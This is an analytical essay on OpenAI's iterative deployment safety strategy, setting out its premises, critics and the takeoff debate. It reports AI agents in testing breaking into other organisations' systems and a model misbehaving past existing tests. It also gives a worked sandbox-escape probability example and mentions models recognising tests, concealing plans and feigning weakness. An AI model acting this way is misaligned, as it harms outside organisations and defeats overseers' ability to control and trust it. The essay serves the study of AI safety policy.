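# Iterative deployment as OpenAI's safety philosophy on the way to AGI

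## OpenAI's statements and the meaning of iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing a powerful AI system, watching how people use it and what goes wrong, and applying the lessons to a stronger system, which it then releases. Most software companies work in a similar way, but since 2023 OpenAI's leaders have made the unusual claim that this is the best way to safely reach AI that is generally smarter than people.

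### OpenAI and its vocabulary

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger research. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a reorganisation announced on 28 October 2025 turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put the company's value at $852 billion in June 2026, when it took a preliminary step towards selling shares to the public. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote most of the relevant statements.

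OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In February 2023 it described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The 2018 OpenAI Charter defines it more demandingly, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A system might be cleverer than nearly everyone in conversation and still not meet the Charter's definition, because it could not complete a job without help. Time noted in its coverage of Altman that no definition of AGI is universally accepted, so a claim that AGI is near, or here, means little until the speaker says which definition they are using.

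Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at most or all intellectual work. OpenAI treats it as different from AGI in degree. Altman wrote in 2023 that the first AGI would be one point on a continuum and progress would probably continue past it.

Alignment means making an AI system act on the goals and limits that its developers and users intend, and misalignment is a failure to do so. OpenAI's March 2025 description of misalignment is somewhat broader and covers behaviour that conflicts with "relevant human values" as well as with instructions. Its examples include a model that causes harmful side effects while acting for its user and a model that undermines human control. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the system does what its user wants but the user wants something bad, such as a phishing campaign.

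Deployment means putting a trained model to use on real tasks, as opposed to training it or testing it in a laboratory. OpenAI deploys models through its own products, such as ChatGPT, and through an API, an interface that lets other developers build a model into their software while the model itself stays on OpenAI's computers. A model may go to a few dozen trusted testers or to hundreds of millions of people, and much of the disagreement over OpenAI's strategy is about how widely to release a given model.

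### The statements, 2023 to 2025

Altman set out the strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT launched. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience running them in the real world, because he thought a gradual transition to a world with AGI was better than a sudden one. He added that the company was becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and that it would change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

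In that text, Altman wrote of "deploying less powerful versions" of the technology and, in the passage on changing course, of "continuous deployment", but he never used the phrase "iterative deployment". He meant the same thing, but the wording can mislead. Software engineers already use "continuous deployment" for the automatic release of every code change that passes its tests. And when OpenAI later wrote of a "continuous world", it meant the pace at which AI capability grows, not a release policy.

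The now standard term appears in OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (5 April 2023), a more practical document that covers child protection, privacy and factual accuracy as well as release policy. Its main argument about deployment is that developers can learn only so much in the laboratory, because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. OpenAI therefore described releasing new systems gradually, with safeguards in place, to "a steadily broadening group of people". It also reported spending more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, so iterative deployment allowed for safety work between training and release.

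Altman made the claim in its boldest form in January 2025, in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog. He called iterative and gradual release into the world "the best way to make an AI system safe". He also said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence. Most of the post recounts his dismissal and return in November 2023 and the company's growth, and it gives no argument for the claim about safety.

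The fullest statement came two months later, in March 2025, with OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. Here OpenAI explained that it had once imagined AGI arriving as a single sudden moment and had come to see it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the post continues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI then listed five principles:

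1. Embracing uncertainty: treating safety as a science and learning from iterative deployment, not from theoretical principles alone.
2. Defense in depth: stacking safeguards so that a safety incident occurs only if all of them fail.
3. Methods that scale: looking for safety techniques that grow more effective as models grow more capable.
4. Human control: developing AI that "elevates humanity and promotes democratic ideals", with people able to supervise it and intervene.
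5. Community effort: treating safety as the shared responsibility of companies, academics, governments and the public.

Iterative deployment is only one part of OpenAI's stated approach to safety. In the body of the post, OpenAI lists it under the first principle, alongside rigorous measurement (building tests for dangerous capabilities and running them throughout training and deployment) and proactive risk mitigation (starting on a safeguard before the harm it addresses has appeared). OpenAI also referred difficult trade-offs to its Preparedness Framework, a policy first issued in December 2023 that ties safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability.

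The term "iterative deployment" was almost two years old by March 2025, and the practice was older, though Fortune (2025) presented it as one of two new ideas in that month's post. The post added a theory of why the practice should work, based on the expectation of steady progress. OpenAI has since revised the post. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version in which the expectation of a sudden jump to AGI leads developers to treat present systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". In the current version, safety lessons come from treating them with "outsized caution". The small edit drops the suggestion that the earlier caution had simply been an error.

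Altman returned to the subject on 11 December 2025 in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), a post for the anniversary of the company's founding. He described iterative deployment as releasing AI at an early stage, which lets people develop intuitions about it and lets society "co-evolve" with it. He wrote that the strategy had been "quite controversial at the time", but that he now considered it one of OpenAI's best decisions ever and that it had become the industry standard.

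Altman offered no evidence for that last claim, which could mean two different things. It could mean that OpenAI's rivals release one model after another, which they plainly do, as any company with a product would. It could also mean that they do so because they regard release as a way to make later models safe, but the existence of competing chatbots does not show that.

Altman also wrote in *Ten years* that OpenAI was almost certain to build superintelligence within another decade. The company has addressed that prospect mainly in separate statements, published in May 2023, November 2025 and November 2026. In the latest, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

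OpenAI's position on deployment itself has changed little since. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) traced the strategy back to 2019, when OpenAI was nervous about releasing the language model GPT-2. He now considers that worry misplaced, but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. He added that iterative deployment was not meant to be OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company also had to build safe systems and continue its technical work on alignment. The April 2026 post also lists five principles of its own (democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability), but these apply to the company as a whole and do not replace the five of March 2025.

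### What counts as iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger systems for real use and applying what the developer learns from each to make the next one safer. A company that released a better model every few months but learned nothing about safety from them would not be practicing iterative deployment.

OpenAI said in March 2025 that iterative deployment had three purposes: improving its understanding of safety and misuse, giving society time to adapt, and putting the benefits of AI into people's hands. Only the first requires OpenAI to learn anything. Society could adapt to new models and benefit from them even if OpenAI never examined a conversation. In *Ten years*, Altman mentions intuitions and co-evolution but not using lessons from one model to make the next safer, so the strategy he praises is looser than the one OpenAI had set out nine months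 earlier. Both are called iterative deployment, but evidence that one has worked is not necessarily evidence for the other.

OpenAI described how one cycle of iterative deployment worked before it used that name. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), by Miles Brundage and seven colleagues at OpenAI, describes an approach that "emphasizes continuous iteration". The company began with a risk analysis before release, using safety tests and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It then opened the model to a small group of users and ran pilot projects with a few customers to try out uses that seemed risky or unfamiliar, such as generating long texts. To monitor use, OpenAI reviewed what customers were building and capped how much they could generate. After incidents and major releases, it reviewed what had happened. It applied the lessons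 to larger launches only after these steps.

OpenAI's early releases informed later ones. In June 2020, OpenAI opened its API to developers and researchers and offered GPT-3 through it, at first as a private beta. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow users' intentions, came next, and developers overwhelmingly preferred it. Altman recalls in *Reflections* that staff had also noticed how much developers enjoyed talking to the model on the API's test page. They built a demonstration around that, partly in the hope of making their models better and safer, and launched it as ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI learned about both safety and what people wanted to use from these releases, and it is hard to separate the two from outside.

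Three other practices resemble iterative deployment and often occur alongside it. Staged release means releasing one model in steps, to more people or in larger versions, with a check between steps. The standard example is GPT-2, which OpenAI published in versions of increasing size over about nine months in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals gave time to analyse risks and benefits before the next version. The 2022 cycle includes a staged release, since each model starts with few users and gains more.

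In a staged release, what a developer learns from the first thousand users bears on the same model, or a close relative of it, when it reaches the next million. In iterative deployment, the lessons have to carry over to a new and more capable system, perhaps one trained in a different way. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in March 2025, when it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Altman blurs the distinction in *Reflections* by writing about making *an* AI system safe by releasing *it* gradually, which, read literally, is a case for staged release.

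Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems before, or without, any public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a clear example. OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods and found that it misbehaved in ways existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring, and then restored limited use. It credited this to having "deployed iteratively". The feedback came from real work, but the case involved one model and a few insiders, and people outside the company could not adapt to a system they had never used. Of the three purposes OpenAI named in 2025, internal deployment can serve the first directly and the other two hardly at all.

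Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, leaves the developer with the least control after release. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. OpenAI ended the staged release of GPT-2 in November 2019 by publishing the code and weights of the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Such a release may well form part of an iterative strategy, but it weakens the feedback that the strategy relies on. When a model is behind an API, OpenAI can see misuse and act on it, a benefit it stressed in April 2023, and can withdraw the model if necessary. It can do neither with copies on other people's computers. In the March 2025 post, OpenAI accordingly wrote that a decision to share the weights of increasingly capable models should include considering how a malicious party might modify them.

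According to the same post, if a model's risks came to outweigh its benefits, OpenAI might test it in secure settings, deploy it only in constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or release tools and technologies that the AI had developed "rather than the AI itself". With the last option, OpenAI would still learn from running the system, but the public would see only what it produced and would not get the experience of each new level of AI that Altman described in 2023.

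## The argument for deploying step by step

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment can be laid out as six premises and a conclusion, though OpenAI has never published it as a step-by-step argument. Its parts are spread across *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) and *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), and OpenAI relies on some of them without discussing them much.

### Six premises and a conclusion

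1. Theory alone cannot predict how powerful AI will fail or how people will use it. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that "what seems right in theory often plays out more strangely than expected in practice".
2. Deploying weaker systems reveals failures that earlier testing misses. Iterative deployment, OpenAI wrote in 2025, "helps us understand threats from real world use".
3. Those lessons carry over to stronger systems, because progress comes in small steps. OpenAI's 2025 view was that the first AGI is "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".
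4. Gradual release gives society time to adapt. Altman wrote in 2023 that a gradual transition "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening".
5. Mistakes on the way are small enough to correct. In the 2023 statement, people can work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".
6. Deploying does not add more danger than the learning removes. OpenAI's 2025 phrase was that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

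OpenAI argues that releasing successively stronger systems is the safest way to reach AGI. In 2023 Altman wrote that the aim was to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which a developer switches on a system unlike any it has handled before and so powerful that nobody can undo a serious mistake. OpenAI hopes to take a series of smaller risks instead, learning something from each about the next. By writing "minimize", Altman allowed that some one-shot scenarios might remain.

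Two of the quotations support less than the argument needs. When Altman wrote in 2023 that the stakes were still relatively low, he was explaining why it was a good time for people to decide collectively what they wanted. He gave no reason to think errors would stay correctable as systems grew stronger, and the word "while" suggests he expected the period to end. In October 2026 he made a rough distinction between kinds of harm. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he thought the world would have to put up with some "bad things" done with AI, but not with "catastrophic risks". Premise 5 (mistakes are small enough to correct) holds for the bad things but not for the catastrophes, so it matters a great deal whether a developer can predict which kind a release is likely to produce.

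The claim that deployment aids safety is also conditional. OpenAI's full sentence begins "In the continuous world view", so the claim applies if AI capability grows steadily. On OpenAI's account, anyone who expects a sudden jump has no reason to accept premise 6 (deploying does not add more danger than it removes). OpenAI said in 2023 that the balance might one day tip against deployment because of harms such as empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. Premise 6 is therefore a judgement about present conditions, and OpenAI accepts that it may not hold later.

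### Why the conclusion needs premises 2 to 6

If premise 2 is false, and release teaches a developer only what good testing would have shown, then the developer reaches AGI knowing no more than if it had kept every earlier model in the laboratory. The releases may have been profitable and useful, but they have not made the step to AGI any less risky.

The result is much the same if premise 3 fails, meaning that companies do learn from release but the lessons stop applying to more capable systems. A company might learn exactly how to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice and still know very little about supervising a system that can plan for months and recognise when it is being tested. It might also be more confident than a company with no experience of release.

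Premise 4 (gradual release gives society time to adapt) concerns a different group of people. If it is false, OpenAI's engineers might still learn everything they need, but legislators, employers and schools would be as unprepared for the strong system as if it had appeared overnight. A purely technical argument could omit this premise, but OpenAI's needs it because OpenAI's conclusion is about how the world gets to AGI, and because Altman's main reason in 2023 for preferring a gradual transition was that it lets people and institutions adjust.

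If premise 5 is false, and one of the intermediate mistakes is too large to correct, then the release that caused it was itself a one-shot scenario. Nobody would have recognised it at the time, because the developer expected another chance. If premise 6 is false, OpenAI may still learn everything it hopes to, but the harm from deploying outweighs the value of the lessons. For example, each release might push rivals to move faster, so that the dangerous systems arrive before anyone has had time to use those lessons.

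The conclusion therefore needs all five of these premises, which makes it less certain than any one of them. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 59 per cent. The premises are linked, though. If progress is smooth, lessons are more likely to carry over, mistakes to stay small and society to keep up, so the combined chance is higher than 59 per cent. The same link means that a single large jump in capability could defeat three premises at once.

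Lessons can carry over in part, and a premise can be true of this year's models but false of those three years later. The argument is best read as a claim that releasing in steps is safer than the alternatives within some range of capability, though it is hard to say where that range ends.

Premise 1 (theory alone cannot predict how AI will fail or how people will use it) explains why OpenAI wants experience from deployment. If theory could predict every failure, OpenAI would not need step-by-step deployment to learn, but the policy would still do no net harm and give society time as long as premises 4 to 6 held. Refuting premise 1 would therefore remove much of the motive for the policy without showing that it is dangerous. Proving premise 1 would not support the other five.

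### Theory against experience

OpenAI has given two reasons for premise 1. Altman's reason in 2023 was that, as in any new field, "most expert predictions have been wrong so far", which made it very difficult to plan in a vacuum. He was writing about questions that society would face, such as what AI systems are allowed to do, how to combat bias and how to deal with lost jobs. He is surely right that nobody can answer these beforehand, because the answers depend on what people choose to do with the technology. His reason applies less to technical failures. An expert who cannot guess which jobs AI will change first might still be able to predict that a system trained to get high scores will look for ways to cheat.

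Experts' record of wrong forecasts is also a reason to be unsure that progress will come in small steps, as premise 3 requires, because that is itself an expert prediction. OpenAI has already changed its mind about it once, and in 2025 it described itself as "open to being wrong about our expectation on how progress will unfold".

OpenAI's second reason, from 2025, is that safety is an empirical science. It wrote that it takes incremental steps, measuring and testing continuously, rather than working "backward from hypothetical end states." Working backward would mean imagining a finished superintelligence, asking what could go wrong, and deducing what its builders must get right beforehand. A mistake in the imagined end state would spoil everything deduced from it, and no experiment could correct the mistake until the system existed.

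This is a good reason to experiment, but not necessarily to release models. By science, OpenAI meant standardized measurement, open-minded experimentation and testing, and a company can do most of that internally. As evidence that safety methods can improve along with models, OpenAI cited findings that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in a model's work and that the reasoning ability of its model o1 can improve o1's own alignment. Both findings concern how OpenAI trains and checks its models, and neither seems to have required a public launch. Altman made a similar point in 2023, when he wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from "working with our most capable models", which requires building such models but not releasing them.

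Altman restated premise 1 more strongly on 18 November 2026, when he and Brockman appeared at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference in New York. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI two days before the session, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental systems adequately. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

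Altman conceded that the incident was a complete mistake but defended the strategy. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), he presented iterative deployment as the only known way to make the technology safe, because some risks emerge only when a product is released into the outside world. In January 2025 he had called it the best way. Brockman recalled that when OpenAI launched its first API, the staff debated whether to build systems without any contact with reality until they were finished, which he considered the most frightening option. He said he would not want to be responsible for switching on such a system without first trying more controlled versions.

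In his story, Brockman compares only two plans, finishing a system in isolation and releasing it in stages. A company could also build in stages, study each version and test it thoroughly, let its own staff use it, and publish the findings without releasing the model. That plan includes the controlled versions Brockman wanted. Internal deployment does little for outsiders, but it still gives the company some contact with reality as it builds.

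Altman's own remark, as reported, leaves the same gap. In 凤凰网's *奥特曼：必须平衡AI安全与发展，没法让所有人满意* (2026), a Chinese account of The New York Times's coverage, he said that the only known way to ensure safety was to face reality. Almost anybody could agree with that, but the claim that developers must face reality by releasing successive models to customers is much more contentious. It also fits badly with his April 2026 statement that iterative deployment was never meant to be OpenAI's only safety strategy.

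The Hugging Face incident is decent evidence for premise 1 but poor evidence for release. Altman recalled a message from a safety team member who had never seen anything like it and thought nobody else had either. If people whose job is to anticipate such behaviour were that surprised, theory had not prepared them well. But OpenAI discovered the behaviour while testing its own agents, not through customers using a product. It learned from the incident and moved a quarter of its production engineers to safety and security work. If its containment had held, it could have learned at least part of this with less harm to other organisations.

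Altman also said at the summit that it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. That period began, almost to the week, with the release of ChatGPT, and he believes iterative deployment became the industry standard during it. He was probably thinking of competition, since he complained in the same session of a "race dynamic in the fog of war". Even so, if iterative deployment had been working as intended, the industry should have been better prepared than he implied.

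### Proof, safety cases and laboratory research

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, objected to the 2025 statement. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that OpenAI appeared unwilling to rely on "math proving that the system is safe" and preferred to test systems in a secure environment. He thought it made sense to use every available tool, so he found it strange that OpenAI would announce it was relying less on such proofs.

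The objection is a little unfair if taken literally. OpenAI wrote of learning from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", and the word "just" leaves room for theory. Nobody knows how to prove mathematically that a large language model will behave safely, so OpenAI isn't ignoring an available proof. OpenAI said that formal verification, the mathematical checking of a system against a specification, has been impractical for people to do at scale but that future AI might make it possible.

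Theory includes more than proof, however, and Trager's point is stronger when applied to ordinary reasoning about what a test means. A test shows how one model behaved under certain conditions. To conclude anything about a stronger model, a developer needs a theory, even an unwritten one, of why the first model behaved well and whether the same cause will still operate in the second. Premises 1 and 3 are therefore in some tension, because the less a developer trusts theory, the less reason it has to believe that the lessons of one system apply to the next.

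OpenAI has since come to rely more on arguments it makes in advance. In September 2026, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Altman said that the company now prepares explicit "safety cases" before some of its most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Much of the evidence may come from earlier models, but the argument concerns a model that does not yet exist. Altman explained that earlier frameworks had focused on deploying finished models, while the new approach had to cover development.

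OpenAI went further in the same direction with *People must remain in control of the future*, its November 2026 essay on limiting superintelligence. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. OpenAI also argued that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. Nobody has observed such a system, so OpenAI reached this conclusion by reasoning about a hypothetical end state, the method it had set aside in 2025. It was right to do so, since waiting for experience would defeat the purpose of the limit.

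Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. His main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan for alignment in case today's methods fail completely (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He speaks for himself and not for the board, but such a backup makes sense only if experience with current methods might not be enough.

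Altman sent a draft of the 2023 statement to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers the race to build superintelligence likely to end in disaster. Beside the passage about society and AI evolving together, Soares objected that there are ways other than release to learn as much as possible from existing systems, including transparency, legibility and interpretability (research that tries to explain how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour). He also thought that if progress in capability stopped immediately, researchers would still have many years of alignment work to catch up on. Altman published the passage with only small changes of wording.

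Soares's point is compatible with premise 1, because interpretability is itself a way of learning from real systems, but it implies that this learning does not require public release. A researcher can examine a model that no customer has used and see things that no number of conversations would reveal, such as whether the model represents a fact that it leaves out of its answers. But interpretability cannot yet fully explain why a large model does what it does, and a laboratory cannot reproduce how millions of people with their own purposes would use it.

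That last limit suggests how far premise 1 goes. The premise covers both use and failure. OpenAI's case is strong for use, because nobody foresees every scam, dependency or clever application, and only people outside the company can supply them. For failures in the model itself, such as deceiving its operators or evading supervision, developers have several sources of evidence besides release, and those sources give them more control over the conditions. Premise 1 rules out designing a very powerful system from first principles and switching it on untested, which neither Trager nor Soares proposes. It doesn't establish how much of the necessary experience has to come from the public.

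## Continuous and sudden progress

In March 2025 OpenAI linked its case for deployment to a change in how it expected AGI to arrive. It had once expected a "discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but it now saw AGI as one point in a series of systems.

The two views lead to opposite policies. If AGI will arrive in a single jump, a developer can learn little about it from earlier systems. It can practice by handling each one as carefully as it means to handle AGI, but it will learn nothing useful for the jump by releasing them, and may bring the jump closer. If AGI will be the next in a long line of systems, the current system is the best available guide to it. What a developer learns about that system's faults and misuse will probably stay useful, so deployment helps safety. OpenAI added that people in the field had seen the release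 of ChatGPT as either a setback or a learning opportunity for safety, depending on which kind of progress they expected.

OpenAI offered little evidence for the continuous view beyond the remark that models had been growing more useful "steadily over the years". That remark is about the past, and steady growth in usefulness is only one of several things people mean by continuity.

### Three kinds of continuity

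Capability growth is smooth if the abilities of the best existing system rise without leaps. Release steps are small if each system a developer deploys is only a little stronger than the one before. Safeguards are durable if those that kept one system safe also work on the next.

Even if capability grows smoothly, the jump between releases can be large, because its size depends on how often a developer releases models as well as how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles between releases for a developer that releases a model every four months, and grows eightfold for one that waits a year.

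Smooth growth also doesn't make safeguards durable. Suppose a developer tests its models in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet, and a model can break out only by getting ten steps right in a row. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each one right 60 per cent of the time breaks out in about 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 70 per cent per step, it breaks out in about 3 per cent of attempts, at 80 in 11 per cent, at 90 in 35 per cent, and at 99 in 90 per cent. Each model is only modestly better than the last at each step. After the first two, the developer could truthfully report that its sandbox had held almost every time, but three models later the same sandbox would stop only about one attempt in ten.

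A developer could anticipate this by measuring success at each step instead of counting escapes, because per-step success rises steadily from the start. A developer therefore gets warning from smooth growth only if it already has a good idea of how its safeguard might fail and tracks the right quantity.

### GPT-2 in 2019 and in OpenAI's later account

OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of caution suited to a discontinuous world. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced the model on 14 February. OpenAI withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and code, and published a much smaller version. It released the larger versions in steps, the last on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

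| Release | Parameters | Size relative to the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 2.9 times |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 2.2 times |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 2.0 times |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Between releases, OpenAI monitored online forums for misuse and gave outside researchers access to the larger versions of GPT-2. By August, partners at Cornell University had found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples beforehand to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work. OpenAI said the findings made it more cautious about releasing language models in general, although it published the 774-million-parameter version at the same time.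 In November, it reported that readers had given the three larger versions average credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest.

As the capability of OpenAI's models rose smoothly, one safeguard gradually grew weaker. OpenAI had hoped that software could detect machine-written text, but it found that the output of larger models was harder to detect and expected the trend to continue. Its best detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. A detector that was wrong about 5 per cent of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million genuine posts, while one that was wrong about 0.1 per cent would flag 1,000. The safeguard had been inadequate from the start, but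 OpenAI released the model anyway because it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

That finding has limits. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* explains that OpenAI monitored public discussion, where the people who talked about misusing GPT-2 showed little technical skill. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not easily observe state-backed groups.

In March 2025 OpenAI attributed its initial refusal to release GPT-2 to its earlier expectation that AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in the 2019 discussions and later led policy research at the company, objected publicly. Nolan reported that Brundage called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and said it had foreshadowed that approach, because OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. Brundage wrote that "none of it" had depended on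 thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He also feared that the new account placed the burden of proof on people who urge caution.

The evidence from 2019 supports Brundage's account of the motive. The February announcement, which he co-wrote, lists misleading news, impersonation, abusive content and spam as reasons for withholding the model, and never mentions AGI. It also describes the decision as an experiment that might prove wrong, made because the field would eventually need norms for publishing risky work.

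In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane quotes a senior OpenAI employee who called the decision about GPT-2 partly "a symbolic thing". The employee said that progress was rapid and would speed up, and that the field had to change its publication norms while doing so still seemed like a joke, or it would not be ready when the norms mattered. OpenAI's 2025 account is therefore right that GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal, but wrong that rehearsing makes sense only if AGI will come suddenly. The employee expected fast, continuing progress, and new norms take years to establish in either case.

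Brundage overstated the resemblance a little. OpenAI trained the four versions of GPT-2 in the same way, and each was two or three times the size of the last. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. The staged release was a careful test of how well lessons from one model apply to the next after a small increase in size, but not after a large one. Mowshowitz defends the 2019 decision by arguing that OpenAI could test whether the model was harmless and still turn it off. That describes the later models behind OpenAI's API better than it describes GPT-2, because OpenAI could not withdraw the versions it had published and could only decline to publish the next size.

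### Phase changes and small steps

Mowshowitz agreed in March 2025 that releasing models iteratively was a net benefit for the time being, but he thought OpenAI's assumption of continuous progress was far too strong. He uses "phase change" to mean a point between models where existing precautions stop working or no longer match the new threats. He listed several past releases that had felt discontinuous to him: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT), GPT-4, o1 (which reasons at length in writing before it answers) and Deep Research (which investigates a question on the web and writes a report).

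All five opened up new uses, so the list is decent evidence that some releases were bigger steps than others. It is weaker evidence for phase changes as he defines them, because he does not identify a precaution that failed at any of the five. He expects the most important changes to come later, when safeguards may fail just as capabilities make failure more dangerous. He thinks these are likely to happen together because greater capability is one of the main reasons safeguards would fail.

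He also mentions that smooth growth could have sudden effects. If a job consists of ten linked tasks and an AI can do nine of them, a person still has to do the tenth, and the whole job moves at that person's pace. Once the AI can do the tenth, the person is no longer needed and the work can run at machine speed. The AI has improved by only one task out of ten, but this may completely change how people use it and how closely anyone supervises it. A company that had studied the nine-task version in use would have seen it only with a person present.

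OpenAI's own post partly supports Mowshowitz. In the same paragraph that contrasts the two kinds of world, OpenAI calls models that reason in writing a "new paradigm", and it later warns that lessons from different training methods are not definitive for future ones. Scores can rise steadily through a change of training method even as what a developer learned under the old method becomes less reliable.

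Robert Trager told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company deploys models very often and changes little each time. He said this might not be practical for OpenAI, because some of its systems could differ greatly from what it had released before. He was not convinced by the argument that each system's impact would differ little from that of the next.

A developer can make the public's steps smaller by releasing intermediate versions more often. It has less control when a new training method produces a new ability all at once. Caution can also make the public's steps larger. If a company studies a model internally for a year and then releases its successor instead, progress that the company saw in two steps reaches the public in one. Trager's condition is therefore easiest to meet with systems that a developer has little reason to hold back.

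### The case for a gradual takeoff

The argument for smooth growth predates OpenAI's statements and is part of a debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted by AI Impacts, called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

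*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently grows by roughly 3 per cent a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year, a rate the world economy has never reached. Christiano's slow takeoff would be moderate in Bostrom's terms, but it would still be extremely disruptive.

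His main argument was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That AGI, he argued, would have nearly as large an effect on the economy and on military power, so the world will already have changed dramatically by the time the full version appears. He expected the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI to be years, not months or decades. He thought the history of technology supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

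Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed this in an exchange with Christiano, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises. Yudkowsky argued that progress can look gradual in hindsight, once people know what to measure, even if it didn't at the time. The blog illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Few people notice when it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely when it goes from 66 to 200, even though the growth rate is the same.

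Yudkowsky's other main example was evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to language, science and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a large improvement could remain available until evolution made it by chance. He argued that AI's usefulness should grow smoothly because companies are trying to make AI useful and will adopt such improvements as soon as they find them. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not selected early humans for building nuclear plants either, and that general ability may still arrive suddenly. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

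Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee example is persuasive about usefulness but less reassuring about safety. He added that features which nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time" in human technology. Companies mostly don't set out to improve the abilities that would defeat a safeguard, such as recognising a test or concealing a plan, and these appear as by-products of training for something else. If Christiano is right about why usefulness grows smoothly, the same reasoning gives less assurance that these abilities will. Yudkowsky's suggestion that a capable AI might pretend to be weaker than it is makes the problem worse, since a developer that learns by watching its systems would then underestimate them.

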